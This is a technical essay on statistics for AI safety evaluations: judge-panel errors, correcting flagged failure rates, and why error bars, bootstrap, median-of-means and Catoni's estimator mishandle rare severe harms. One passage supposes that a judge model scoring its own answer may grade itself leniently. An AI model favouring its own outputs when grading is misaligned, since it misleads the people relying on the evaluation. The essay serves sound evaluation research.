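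A panel can also be wrong without any faulty outlier. One question described a girl with fever, a rash and an enlarged liver and spleen who had just returned from Indonesia. The model answered typhoid fever, the textbook diagnosis. Four judges scored the factual harm between 0.5 and 0.7, partly because the answer did not discuss other possible diagnoses, and the fifth gave 0.3. The median was 0.6, so the system classified the answer as critical. The fifth judge was probably right, although it was also the model that had written the answer and may have been lenient with itself. One of the other four had returned an unfilled template instead of reasons. No physicians labelled the answers, so nobody knows how many of the critical verdicts are mistakes.

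Here the dissenter thought the answer was safe. It is more worrying when a lone judge sees severe harm that the others miss. In a fact-checking study, *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 wrong verdicts by three-judge panels. In 13 of them, one judge had correctly noticed that the evidence conflicted, but the other two outvoted it. The study selected cases in which the panel was wrong, so it doesn't show that lone dissenters are usually right. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that when judges tend to approve too readily, letting a small minority veto an approval gives more accurate results than a majority vote.

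Suppose five independent judges each have 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate. About 59 of 2,400 outputs will get exactly one flag, and practically none of those will be real failures. Now suppose a tenth of severe failures take special knowledge, such as chemistry, to recognize, and only one judge has it. About 98% of that judge's lone flags are still false, but the majority vote misses nearly all the failures of this kind. Testers should therefore not let a lone flag decide the score, but someone with the relevant knowledge should read the output.

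### Looking for missed failures

Re-scoring the flagged outputs doesn't find severe failures that every judge scored low, so testers should also read a random sample of low-scored outputs. This can expose a judge that overlooks a common kind of harm, but it is a weak check on rare failures. If a sample of 300 contains no severe failure, the rate among low-scored outputs could still be as high as 1%, ten times the overall severe-failure rate in the running example. To lower that upper limit to 0.01%, testers would have to read about 30,000 outputs and find no severe failure.

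Testers can estimate sensitivity with less work by giving the judge a set of known severe failures. This estimate doesn't need to be as precise as the one for the false-positive rate. If testers think sensitivity is 90% when it is 80%, their corrected failure rate will be too low by about a ninth. The known failures should resemble the ones the model produces, including subtle ones.

### Correcting the rate

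Testers who can't read every flagged output can estimate how many flags are false and subtract them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen developed for medical screening in 1978. For failures, it is

severe rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the exact values from the running example, this gives (0.005895 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005) = 0.001, which is correct. In practice, the false-positive rate is an estimate too. Suppose people check 2,000 harmless outputs and count how many the judge flags. The expected number is 10, but chance alone can easily make it 6 or 14:

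| False flags found | Estimated false-positive rate | Corrected severe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.32% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.21% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| 12 | 0.6% | −0.01% |
| 14 | 0.7% | −0.12% |

About a quarter of such checks will find 6 or fewer, or 14 or more. To estimate the corrected rate to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 95,000 harmless outputs, even if they knew the other two quantities exactly.

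Lee and colleagues carry this uncertainty into the confidence interval. Write r for the severe rate, f for the flagged rate, s for sensitivity and a for the false-positive rate. If the test has n outputs and people have labelled m₁ severe and m₀ other outputs to measure the judge, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + r²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − r)²a(1 − a)/m₀] / (s − a)²

For n = 2,400, m₁ = 100 and m₀ = 2,000, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points, which is 2.5 times the rate. The sensitivity term contributes almost nothing to it. If people read the 14 flagged outputs and remove the false ones without making mistakes, a = 0 and the standard error falls to about 0.07 points. Reading the flagged outputs is therefore better than checking 2,000 harmless ones when failures are this rare.

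Lee and colleagues found in simulations that their 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. But the true rates increased in steps of 5 percentage points, so the simulations did not cover failures that occur once in a thousand outputs.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use similar corrections to test whether a failure rate is below a set limit. They also derive the condition under which adding a judge makes the test more powerful than using the human labels alone. For a true rate of 0.1% and a limit of 0.2%, the judge above is far from meeting this condition and would need a false-positive rate below about 0.045%. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision for rare failures and suggest using exact binomial bounds in that case.

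Prior knowledge of the judge's error rates can also narrow the estimate, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops this approach. But that knowledge must be very precise. If we know only that the false-positive rate is between 0.4% and 0.6%, the corrected severe rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.21%.

Comparing two models adds another risk, because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of answer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one set of error rates for both models can reverse a comparison while the confidence interval still looks convincing. Fiedler recommends checking whether sensitivity minus the false-positive rate is similar for both models, but this check is too coarse for rare failures. Suppose two models both have a severe rate of 0.1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90%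 on both but a false-positive rate of 0.5% on one and 0.7% on the other. Fiedler's measure barely changes, from 0.895 to 0.893, yet correcting both models with the first set of error rates makes the second model's severe rate look about three times as high as the first's. Testers can avoid this by having the same people read the flagged outputs of both models without knowing which model wrote them.

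## The sample mean and where its error bars fail

Once testers have checked the extreme scores, the simplest estimate of mean harm is the sample mean. A robust estimator is worth using only if it improves on the sample mean. From here on, we assume the scores are correct, so a score of 1,000 is a real severe failure.

### The case for the plain average

The sample mean is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals μ, whatever the distribution of harm. This makes results easy to pool. If ten teams each test 2,400 outputs from the same model, the average of their ten sample means is the sample mean of all 24,000 outputs, which is also unbiased. An estimator that is too low in every test would still be too low after pooling.

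The sample mean also counts every severe failure in full, however unusual it looks. Anyone with the scores can recompute it without choosing how many scores to trim or how to group them.

Theory also supports using the sample mean. Its average squared error is σ²/n, and Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, notes that no estimator has a lower worst-case average squared error for a given variance. If the data are normal, no other estimator can guarantee a smaller margin of error at any confidence level.

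But an unbiased estimate can be too low most of the time. In the running example, the number of severe failures drawn approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, with mean 2.4. In 57% of tests, two or fewer are drawn and the sample mean is below μ. The less common tests with many severe failures give estimates far enough above μ that the average over all tests equals μ.

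If severe failures were ten times rarer and ten times worse, so that one output in 10,000 scored 10,000, the mean harm would still be 1.02. But 79% of tests of 2,400 outputs would contain no severe failure and give a sample mean of about 0.02, while the rest would give about 4.2 or more, so no test of that size could come close to the true mean.

### An interval that shrinks when the test misses the failures

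Testers usually express the uncertainty with a *standard error*, an estimate of how much the sample mean varies from one test to the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook formula, in which s is the standard deviation of the observed scores:

standard error = s/√n

95% interval = sample mean ± 1.96 × s/√n

The justification is the central limit theorem. It states that the sample mean of independent scores with finite variance approaches a normal distribution as n grows. The running example has a finite variance and the test has 2,400 outputs, so the formula seems to apply. With 48 mild failures, it gives these intervals:

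| Severe failures in the sample | Chance (rounded) | 95% interval | Contains 1.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.014 to 0.026 | No, too low |
| 1 | 22% | −0.38 to 1.25 | Yes |
| 2 | 26% | −0.30 to 2.01 | Yes |
| 3 | 21% | −0.14 to 2.68 | Yes |
| 4 | 13% | 0.05 to 3.32 | Yes |
| 5 to 7 | 9% | Starts between 0.28 and 0.78 | Yes |
| 8 or more | 0.3% | Starts at 1.05 or higher | No, too high |

The *coverage* of an interval is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true value. Here it is about 91% instead of 95%, and nearly all the misses understate the harm. The upper end of a 95% interval should fall below the true value in 2.5% of tests, but here it does in 9%. These misses are large, since 0.026 is about one fortieth of the true mean harm. In the version with rarer and worse failures, coverage falls to about 21%.

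The interval fails because the standard error is estimated from the same sample as the mean. The true standard error is σ/√n, or about 0.65. A sample without severe failures gives an estimate of 0.0029, more than 200 times too small. The test therefore looks most precise when it has missed the severe failures. Testers who knew σ could use the sample mean ± 1.26, which would cover the true mean in about 96% of tests, including those with no severe failures. But σ depends almost entirely on how common and how bad severe failures are, which the test is meant to measure.

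As Lugosi and Mendelson point out, the central limit theorem describes a limit and gives no guarantee for a particular sample size. In this test, whether the normal approximation works depends on the expected number of severe failures, 2.4, rather than the number of outputs, 2,400.

### Why the bootstrap fails too

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. The tester draws 2,400 scores at random from the 2,400 observed ones, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The tester computes the mean of this sample, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

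If the original sample has no severe failures, no bootstrap resample can have one. The bootstrap interval then runs from about 0.015 to 0.026, almost the same as the normal interval. If the original sample has one severe failure, the resamples contain from zero to about three copies of it, and the interval extends to 1.27. The bootstrap interval misses the true mean in the same tests as the normal interval, those with no severe failures and those with eight or more, so its coverage is also about 91%.

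Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found the same weakness in simulations of small pass/fail tests with true pass rates between 2% and 98%. The ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals had an overall coverage of 82.5%, rising from 69% with 15 test items to 91% with 100. Its worst-case coverage was 17%. Four variants more elaborate than the ordinary bootstrap had worst-case coverage between 15% and 17%. We would expect coverage about this low from a test of ten items with a 2% pass rate, because 82% of such samples contain no passes. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. When severe failures are rare, the problem persists in much larger tests.

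### What a known variance can guarantee

Testers don't know σ. Even if they did, the sample mean would have a second weakness when they need a very small probability of error.

Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity can stray from its mean, using only its variance. The variance of the sample mean, x̄, is σ²/n, so for any margin t,

P(|x̄ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a margin of error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

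|x̄ − μ| ≤ σ/√(nδ)

For normal data, a much smaller margin is enough when δ is small. This suggests a standard for judging any estimator μ̂. Following Lugosi and Mendelson, an estimator has a *sub-Gaussian guarantee* if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|μ̂ − μ| ≤ Lσ√(log(2/δ)/n)

where log is the natural logarithm and L is a constant that does not depend on the distribution or the sample size. The sample mean of normal data meets this standard with L = √2. The question is whether an estimator can meet it for every distribution with a finite variance, including very skewed ones.

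The two bounds differ in how they depend on δ. For 2,400 outputs and the σ of the running example, the margins are:

| Margin of error | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data, exact | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Sub-Gaussian guarantee with L = √2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Chebyshev's bound | 2.9 | 64.5 |
| Sample mean in the running example, exact | 1.1 | 3.2 |

Chebyshev's margin is 1.6 times the sub-Gaussian one at δ = 0.05 and 22 times at δ = 0.0001. A leaderboard can need a δ that small. If it scores 40 models on 12 hazards, it publishes 480 estimates, and each needs a δ of about 0.0001 to keep the chance of any error below 5%. Catoni makes the same argument for choosing the best of many candidate models.

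A cleverer proof cannot improve Chebyshev's bound much, because some distributions almost attain it. In Catoni's example, a score is nη with probability σ²/(2n²η²), −nη with the same probability, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0 and its variance is σ². Usually all n scores are 0 and the sample mean is exactly right. But if just one score is not 0, the sample mean is off by η. The probability of this is

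(σ²/(nη²)) × (1 − σ²/(n²η²))ⁿ⁻¹

The first factor is Chebyshev's bound on the probability of an error of η, and the second is close to 1 when δ is small. For n = 2,400, δ = 0.05 and the σ of the running example, the extreme scores are about ±6,900 and occur once in 48,000 outputs. The sample mean is then off by 2.9, the full Chebyshev margin, in 4.8% of tests, which is close to the bound of 5%.

Harm scores cannot be negative, but this barely tightens Chebyshev's bound on the sample mean's error. If a score is either 0 or one very large value, the sample mean can still be wrong by nearly Chebyshev's margin with a probability of nearly δ. In that case it is too high, because the test included a failure so rare that it should almost never appear in a test of that size. The sample mean can never be too low by more than μ, because the scores are nonnegative.

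The last row of the table shows that the running example is far from the worst case. Each severe failure moves the sample mean by only 0.42, and more than ten are very unlikely, so the actual margins are close to those for normal data. In the version with rarer and worse failures, the margin at δ = 0.0001 is about 15.7, well above the 9.1 given by the sub-Gaussian formula but far below the 204 given by Chebyshev's. If a test finds no severe failures, testers can't tell which of the two versions they have.

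Some estimators have a sub-Gaussian guarantee for every finite variance, and median-of-means is the simplest. The guarantee alone does not provide error bars, because the margin still contains the unknown σ. Catoni notes that we cannot compute a valid confidence interval from the data if we know only that the variance is finite. We also need something such as an upper limit on the variance or on the scores.

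### Current advice on error bars

Many evaluations report no uncertainty. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found error bars similarly rare in safety research, where the common datasets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. They calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Datasets this small are even less informative about rare failures. Testers who put 500 prompts to the model in the running example have a 61% chance of seeing no severe failure.

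Miller's paper brought standard methods from other sciences to language-model evaluation. It recommends the simple standard error, and a *clustered* standard error when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. Because related scores tend to rise and fall together, the clustered version takes each pair of scores in a group and adds the product of their deviations from the mean. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. Safety tests often contain many variants of one attack, so the same correction applies. But it cannot help when the sample contains no severe failures, because it also uses only the observed scores.

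To compare two models on the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference in their scores on each question. This narrows the confidence interval if the same questions are hard for both models. For severe failures, pairing the scores this way removes most of the noise if both models fail on the same few prompts every time, but gains nothing if every prompt has the same 0.1% chance of a severe answer from either model.

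Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using the central limit theorem for small tests. They simulated pass/fail tests with true pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often with fewer. When every answer is right or every answer is wrong, the interval has zero width, which is a sign to the tester that something is wrong. But in the running example, the mild failures give the interval a small but plausible width even when it is far too low.

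Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they avoid naming a safe minimum sample size because it depends on the context. In the running example, severity scores are so skewed that the interval has lower coverage with 2,400 outputs than it had in their simulated tests with 100.

Arawjo recommends the *Wilson interval* for pass/fail results, as do Bowyer and colleagues. It contains every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) of p. The standard error is calculated from p instead of the observed rate, so the interval has a nonzero width even when the observed rate is zero. If a test finds no severe failures in 2,400 outputs, the Wilson interval for the severe-failure rate runs from 0 to 0.16%, which includes the true rate of 0.1%.

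For numeric scores with a fixed minimum and maximum, Arawjo recommends computing a t-interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back, which keeps it within the possible scores. Arawjo's simulations included scores that were 70% zeros, and the real data included a safety benchmark scored from 0 to 6. But on such scales no single output can outweigh hundreds of others. If we divide the harm scores in the running example by 1,000 and apply an interval of this kind, a sample without severe failures gives an interval of 0.015 to 0.026 on the original scale, which is no better than before. Arawjo's software switches to an exact binomial interval when the width is zero, but here the mild failures keep the width above zero.

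Government guidance does not fill this gap. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) shows that accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on all similar questions need different intervals. It also proposes models of question difficulty that can narrow the interval, but they require more assumptions. These methods address the share of correct answers, not the severity of failures. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers neither red-team testing nor the interpretation of results.

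## Median-of-means

Median-of-means is the simplest estimator with a sub-Gaussian guarantee whenever the variance is finite, and testers can use it without knowing σ. *Optimality in Mean Estimation* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have invented it independently several times since 1983. In a small test for rare severe failures, however, it almost always discards the failures.

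### The algorithm and its guarantee

Given n scores, the tester chooses a number of blocks k and then:

1. shuffles the scores and splits them into k blocks of m = n/k scores each
2. averages the scores in each block
3. reports the median of the k averages

Median-of-means equals the sample mean when there is one block and the median of the scores when there is one block per score. If the number of blocks, k, is even, the tester can average the two middle block means. Some recent work, such as *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), requires an odd k instead.

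The theorem in Lugosi and Mendelson's survey assumes independent scores with variance σ² and sets k = ⌈8 log(1/δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|μ̂ − μ| ≤ σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n)

The proof has two steps. The first applies Chebyshev's inequality within each block. A block average has variance σ²/m, so the probability that it misses μ by more than 2σ/√m is at most

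(σ²/m) / (2σ/√m)² = 1/4

Call a block bad if its average misses by more than that. The second step counts bad blocks. The median can miss by more than 2σ/√m only if at least half the blocks are bad. Since the blocks are independent and each is bad with probability at most 1/4, we expect at most k/4 bad blocks, and the count would have to exceed that by another k/4. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value, gives

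P(at least k/2 bad blocks) ≤ exp(−2k(1/4)²) = exp(−k/8)

Choosing k ≥ 8 log(1/δ) makes this at most δ, and substituting m = n/k into 2σ/√m gives the margin in the theorem. Each block average needs to fall within that margin with probability only 3/4, which Chebyshev's inequality guarantees when the variance is finite. Taking the median then makes an error larger than the margin exponentially less likely as k grows.

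The constants are loose. With 24 blocks, the exact binomial probability of 12 or more bad blocks is at most 0.7%, while the formula gives 5%. The factor √32 is also four times the √2 for the sample mean on normal data, so guaranteeing the same margin takes 16 times as many outputs. Minsker (2022), in *U-statistics of growing order and sub-Gaussian mean estimators with sharp constants*, proves that the factor approaches √π, or about 1.77, when there are many large blocks. With that factor, the same margin takes about 57% more outputs than the sample mean needs on normal data.

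### Why the guarantee allows an estimate of almost zero

For δ = 0.05, the rule gives 24 blocks, so the 2,400 scores in the running example form blocks of 100. In the sample with 48 mild failures and 2 severe ones, a block with one severe failure averages about 10. At most two blocks contain a severe failure, and the other 22 or more average about 0.02, so the median is about 0.02, well below the true mean harm of 1.02.

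The result would be the same with no severe failures or with five. It would change substantially only if at least 12 of the 24 blocks contained a severe failure, which happens in about one test in two million. Repeated tests therefore give nearly the same value, but that value is wrong. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) separately bounds how far median-of-means is from its own expected value and how far it is from μ. Here the first distance is rarely more than 0.01 and the second is 1.00.

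The theorem still holds, because the estimate is off by only 1.00 and the margin is 2 × 31.6/√100, or about 6.3. The margin is so wide that reporting zero without running the test would also fall within it.

The margin is this wide because it is proportional to σ, and rare severe failures raise σ far more than they raise μ. If severe failures occur at rate p and score H, they contribute pH to the mean, while σ is about H√p. Ignoring the mild failures, σ/μ is therefore about 1/√p, or 32 in the running example, and

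margin / μ ≈ √(32 log(1/δ) / (np))

The severity H cancels out, so only np, the expected number of severe failures in the test, matters. For δ = 0.05, the margin is smaller than the mean only if np exceeds 96, which takes about 96,000 outputs. In any smaller test, the guarantee allows an estimate of zero.

Dang and colleagues prove a bound that shows more directly where the error comes from. They use about 4.5 log(1/δ) blocks and remove the fraction 0.45 log(1/δ)/n of the probability that lies farthest from the mean. If the remaining distribution has mean μ* and standard deviation σ*, the error is at most

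|μ − μ*| + 3σ*√(4.5 log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the part of the mean that the removed values contributed. For n = 2,400 and δ = 0.05, the removed fraction is about one output in 1,800. In the version of the running example with severe failures ten times rarer and ten times worse, this removes all of them. The first term is then 1.00 and the second only 0.03, so almost all of the possible error is harm that the estimator ignores.

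Dang and colleagues motivate the trimming with a distribution whose rare extreme values account for most of the variance but hardly any of the mean. Ignoring those values adds little bias and makes the estimate far more precise. In a safety test, however, severe failures can account for most of the mean as well as most of the variance, so ignoring them can heavily bias the estimate.

### How large the blocks must be

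The median block contains a severe failure only if more than half of the blocks do. A block of m outputs contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m, which exceeds 1/2 when

m > log 2 / −log(1 − p) ≈ 0.69/p

If severe failures occur once in a thousand outputs (p = 0.001), each block needs at least 693 outputs, so 24 blocks need more than 16,600. At a rate of one in a million, 24 blocks would need about 16.6 million outputs.

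Larger blocks do not remove the bias at once. Median-of-means estimates the median of the distribution of block averages, which equals μ only by coincidence when that distribution is skewed. In the running example, it moves up and down as the blocks grow:

| Outputs (24 blocks) | Outputs per block | Median of a block average |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 14,400 | 600 | 0.03 |
| 24,000 | 1,000 | 1.02 |
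| 36,000 | 1,500 | 0.69 |
| 40,800 | 1,700 | 1.19 |
| 96,000 | 4,000 | 1.02 |

The median block has one severe failure whether blocks contain 1,000 or 1,500 outputs, but the average rises from 1 to 1.5. The number of severe failures in a block approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose median is never more than 0.69 below its mean. Keeping the understatement below 10% therefore requires about 7 expected severe failures per block, or about 166,000 outputs in all. A sample mean of that many outputs has a standard error of only 0.08.

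Near the threshold, the estimate also depends on how the tester shuffles the scores. Suppose a test of 16,632 outputs, or 24 blocks of 693, finds 17 severe failures. The sample mean is 1.04 however the scores are ordered. Median-of-means gives one of three answers:

| Blocks with a severe failure | Share of shuffles | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or fewer | 26% | about 0.03 |
| 12 | 28% | about 0.74 |
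| 13 or more | 46% | about 1.46 |

A developer who dislikes the first estimate can reshuffle the same data and get a different one, so anyone who uses this estimator should choose how to split the scores into blocks before seeing them. The split should not follow the original order if the benchmark lists its prompts by hazard, because one block could then contain most of the dangerous prompts.

### A different estimate for each confidence level

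Because k depends on δ, asking for more confidence changes the estimate as well as its margin of error. With the 24,000 outputs from the running example, δ = 0.05 gives 24 blocks of 1,000 and usually an estimate of about 1.02. With the same scores, δ = 0.0001 gives 74 blocks of about 324, and the estimate falls to about 0.02.

This dependence is not specific to median-of-means. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, show that if we know only that the variance is finite, no single estimator has a sub-Gaussian guarantee over any nontrivial range of confidence levels. Lugosi and Mendelson give a simplified proof that uses Poisson counts, which we can read as numbers of severe failures. Suppose model A averages one severe failure per test, model B averages c, and a test finds exactly c. Given that count, the failures are spread over the outputs with the same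 distribution for both models, so the estimator cannot distinguish them. A count of c is typical for model B, so even a moderate confidence level requires an estimate near c/n. The same count is very unlikely for model A, but a strict enough confidence level still covers it and rules out an estimate that far above 1/n, so no estimator can meet both requirements.

The simplified proof uses confidence levels far stricter than any tester would want; its second δ is below e^(−1,500,000). But Devroye and colleagues prove a broader result, which they note extends to data with only the values 0 and 1, as in a pass/fail benchmark. A single estimator becomes possible if the analyst knows σ to within a constant factor, but safety testers rarely do.

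### Do the refinements remove the bias?

One refinement assumes that the third moment ρ = E|X − μ|³ is finite, as it always is when scores have a maximum. Minsker and Strawn (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*, use this to allow many more blocks, up to a number proportional to √n. The same k then works for a wide range of δ. In Lugosi and Mendelson's version, the error is at most

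(1/c) × [σ√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) + ρk/(2σ²n)]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where c is about 0.32. The second term comes from skewness, and Minsker and Strawn describe it as a bias. It grows with the number of blocks because smaller blocks have more lopsided averages. The bound holds only if

√(log(2/δ)/(2k)) + ρ/(2σ³√m) ≤ 1/4

In the running example, ρ/σ³ is about 31.6. For δ = 0.05, the condition requires at least about 1.9 million outputs, whatever the choice of k and m.

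Minsker and Strawn also simulated a skewed distribution with mean 0.33 and median 0.19. The error of median-of-means stayed mostly flat until the number of blocks passed √n, after which the bias became large. This limit is not general, and the running example is over four times as skewed as their distribution. For its 2,400 outputs, √n is 49, which would permit 24 blocks, whereas Lugosi and Mendelson's formula for keeping the skewness term small, k ≤ (2σ³/ρ)√n, allows only three. This agrees with the block-size rule, since three blocks hold 800 outputs each, just above the threshold of 693. But with k = 3, the original theorem allows an error probability of exp(−3/8), or 69%.

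Another extension covers distributions with infinite variance. If E|X − μ|^(1+α) is finite for some α between 0 and 1, the margin shrinks like n^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 1/2, halving the margin takes eight times as many outputs, compared with four when the variance is finite. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) proves a version of this by replacing Chebyshev's inequality within blocks with one that needs only the lower moment. The extension is useful if harm scores have no upper limit, as with financial losses, and the tester does not need to know α. But the algorithm is unchanged and still takes the median of the block averages, so the bias remains.

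Minsker and Strawn remove the dependence on the shuffle by averaging every possible subset of m scores and taking the median of those averages. There are too many subsets to compute, so in practice the tester draws some at random. Minsker shows that this estimator recovers the precision that ordinary median-of-means loses on normal data and achieves the optimal factor √2, but the proof assumes a continuous distribution, which rules out scores that are mostly exactly 0. A later version, in *Efficient median of means estimator* (Minsker, 2023), builds overlapping subsets from small blocks and requires only slightly more than a finite variance.

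Using all subsets makes the estimate reproducible but leaves it biased. Minsker notes this bias for asymmetric distributions and attributes it mainly to the gap between the mean and the median of a block average. In the sample of 2,400 with two severe failures, only 8% of all subsets of 100 contain a severe failure, so the estimate is still about 0.02. It would take 17 severe failures for most subsets to contain one and the estimate to rise. In the larger test of 16,632 outputs, a single additional severe failure raises the estimate from about 0.03 with 16 to about 1.45 with 17. Averaging the ordinary estimates from many shuffles would make this change less abrupt, giving about 0.89 with 17. But in the sample of 2,400 with two severe failures, every shuffle gives about 0.02, so the average does too.

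Orenstein (2019), in *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means*, changes the method more fundamentally. Instead of using blocks, Orenstein gives every score a random weight, computes the weighted average, repeats this many times and takes the median. With the recommended setting, this is close to

sample mean − s × skewness / (3(n + 2))

where s and the skewness come from the sample. For the 2,400 scores with two severe failures, the correction is 0.14 and the estimate is about 0.71, compared with a sample mean of 0.85. The correction equals the contribution of one third of a severe failure, and it is almost the same however many the sample contains, as long as there is at least one. This avoids the fifty-fold understatement because every severe failure has some weight in every average. But for the same reason the estimate varies almost as much as the sample mean, and it is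 usually a little lower. In Orenstein's simulations of a different estimation problem, the method had smaller average squared errors than the sample mean but a larger bias.

None of these refinements helps when the sample contains no severe failures. Dang and colleagues show why a better formula can't fix this. For any distribution, they construct a second one with a clearly different mean that a sample of size n cannot reliably distinguish from the first. In the version of the running example with rarer and worse failures, the second model has a quarter fewer severe failures than the first, and its mean harm is 0.77 instead of 1.02. The expected number of severe failures in a test of 2,400 outputs is 0.24 for the first model and 0.18 for the second, so most tests of either will find none.

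## Catoni's estimator

Catoni's estimator has a sub-Gaussian guarantee with a much smaller margin of error than median-of-means. It shrinks large scores without ever discarding a severe failure completely. The amount of shrinkage depends on the variance, so testers need an upper limit on the variance before they can use the estimator. They can't get one from a test of ordinary size when severe failures are rare.

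### Shrinking large scores

The sample mean is the value of y that solves

Σ (Xᵢ − y) = 0

where X₁, …, Xₙ are the harm scores. Catoni's estimator replaces each difference with a function that grows more slowly, and solves

Σ ψ(α(Xᵢ − y)) = 0

The usual choice of ψ is

ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0

ψ(x) = −log(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0

Near zero, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so scores close to the estimate count almost in full. For large x, ψ(x) grows only like 2 log x, which shrinks the influence of scores far from the estimate. The scale parameter α (not the tail fraction α used earlier) determines where this shrinking starts, and differences much smaller than 1/α keep nearly their full size. The left-hand side of the equation decreases as y rises, so there is exactly one solution, which a computer can find quickly.

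The theorem assumes independent scores with variance σ² and a sample size n above 2 log(2/δ). Let

η = σ√(2 log(2/δ) / (n − 2 log(2/δ))) and α = η / (σ² + η²)

Then the estimate is within η of μ with probability at least 1 − δ. For large n, this margin is nearly the same as the sample mean's margin on normal data, with L = √2. Lugosi and Mendelson point out that no estimator can have a smaller L.

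### Why the guarantee needs only a variance

Write R(y) for the left-hand side of Catoni's equation. The definition of ψ ensures that exp(ψ(x)) is at most 1 + x + x²/2, whose expected value depends only on the mean and variance of the scores. Because the scores are independent, the expected value of exp(R(y)) is a product of n equal factors, so

E[exp(R(y))] ≤ (1 + α(μ − y) + α²(σ² + (μ − y)²)/2)ⁿ

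Since 1 + z is never more than exp(z), the right-hand side is at most

exp(nα(μ − y) + nα²(σ² + (μ − y)²)/2)

Without ψ, this step would involve the expected value of exp(α(X − y)), which can be enormous or infinite when the scores are heavy-tailed. Markov's inequality now shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

R(y) < nα(μ − y) + nα²(σ² + (μ − y)²)/2 + log(2/δ)

For y = μ + t, the right-hand side is lowest when α = t/(σ² + t²). With this α, it reaches zero at t = η, the smallest t for which any α makes it zero. So R(μ + η) is negative, and because R falls as y rises, the solution of the equation lies below μ + η. A symmetric argument shows that it lies above μ − η. Each argument fails with probability at most δ/2, so both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

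### The running example with the true variance

Take the sample of 2,400 outputs with 48 mild and 2 severe failures, and suppose the tester somehow knows that σ is 31.6. For δ = 0.05, α is about 0.00175. Each severe score then counts as about 830 instead of 1,000, while mild scores keep practically their full value. The estimate is

(48 × 1 + 2 × 830) / 2,400 ≈ 0.71

and the margin is 1.76, compared with 6.3 for median-of-means. Each further severe failure raises the estimate by about 0.35, so there is no threshold below which severe failures have no effect.

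Because the estimator counts only 83% of each severe failure, its estimates average about 0.85 over repeated tests, below the true mean harm of 1.02. But they vary less than the sample mean, and their root-mean-square error is about 0.56, compared with 0.65 for the sample mean. The bias shrinks as tests get larger, because α falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. With 24,000 outputs, a severe score counts as about 965. Catoni stresses the contrast with classical robust statistics, which sets the cut-off according to the amount of contamination and may end up estimating something other than the mean.

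Pooling removes this bias only if the testers pool their scores rather than their estimates. If ten teams each test 2,400 outputs and average their ten estimates, the result is still about 0.85 on average. If they combine their 24,000 scores and solve the equation once, the result is about 0.98 on average.

The theorem also holds for the other functions ψ that Catoni permits, of which the one above shrinks large scores least. The one that shrinks them most stops growing at log 2, so each severe score counts as only 396 and the estimate is 0.35, half the estimate from the function above. Both estimates have the same guaranteed margin of 1.76. A tester who uses Catoni's method should therefore report which function they used. The function above is the better choice for harm scores because its estimate stays closest to the sample mean.

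### What happens when the variance is wrong

The calculation above used the true σ, which testers don't have. This table shows what happens to the same 2,400 scores if the tester supplies other values:

| σ supplied | Severe score counts as | Estimate | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 29 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 133 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 31.6 (true value) | 830 | 0.71 | 1.76 |
| 99.5 | 965 | 0.82 | 5.5 |
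| 500 | 998 | 0.85 | 27.8 |

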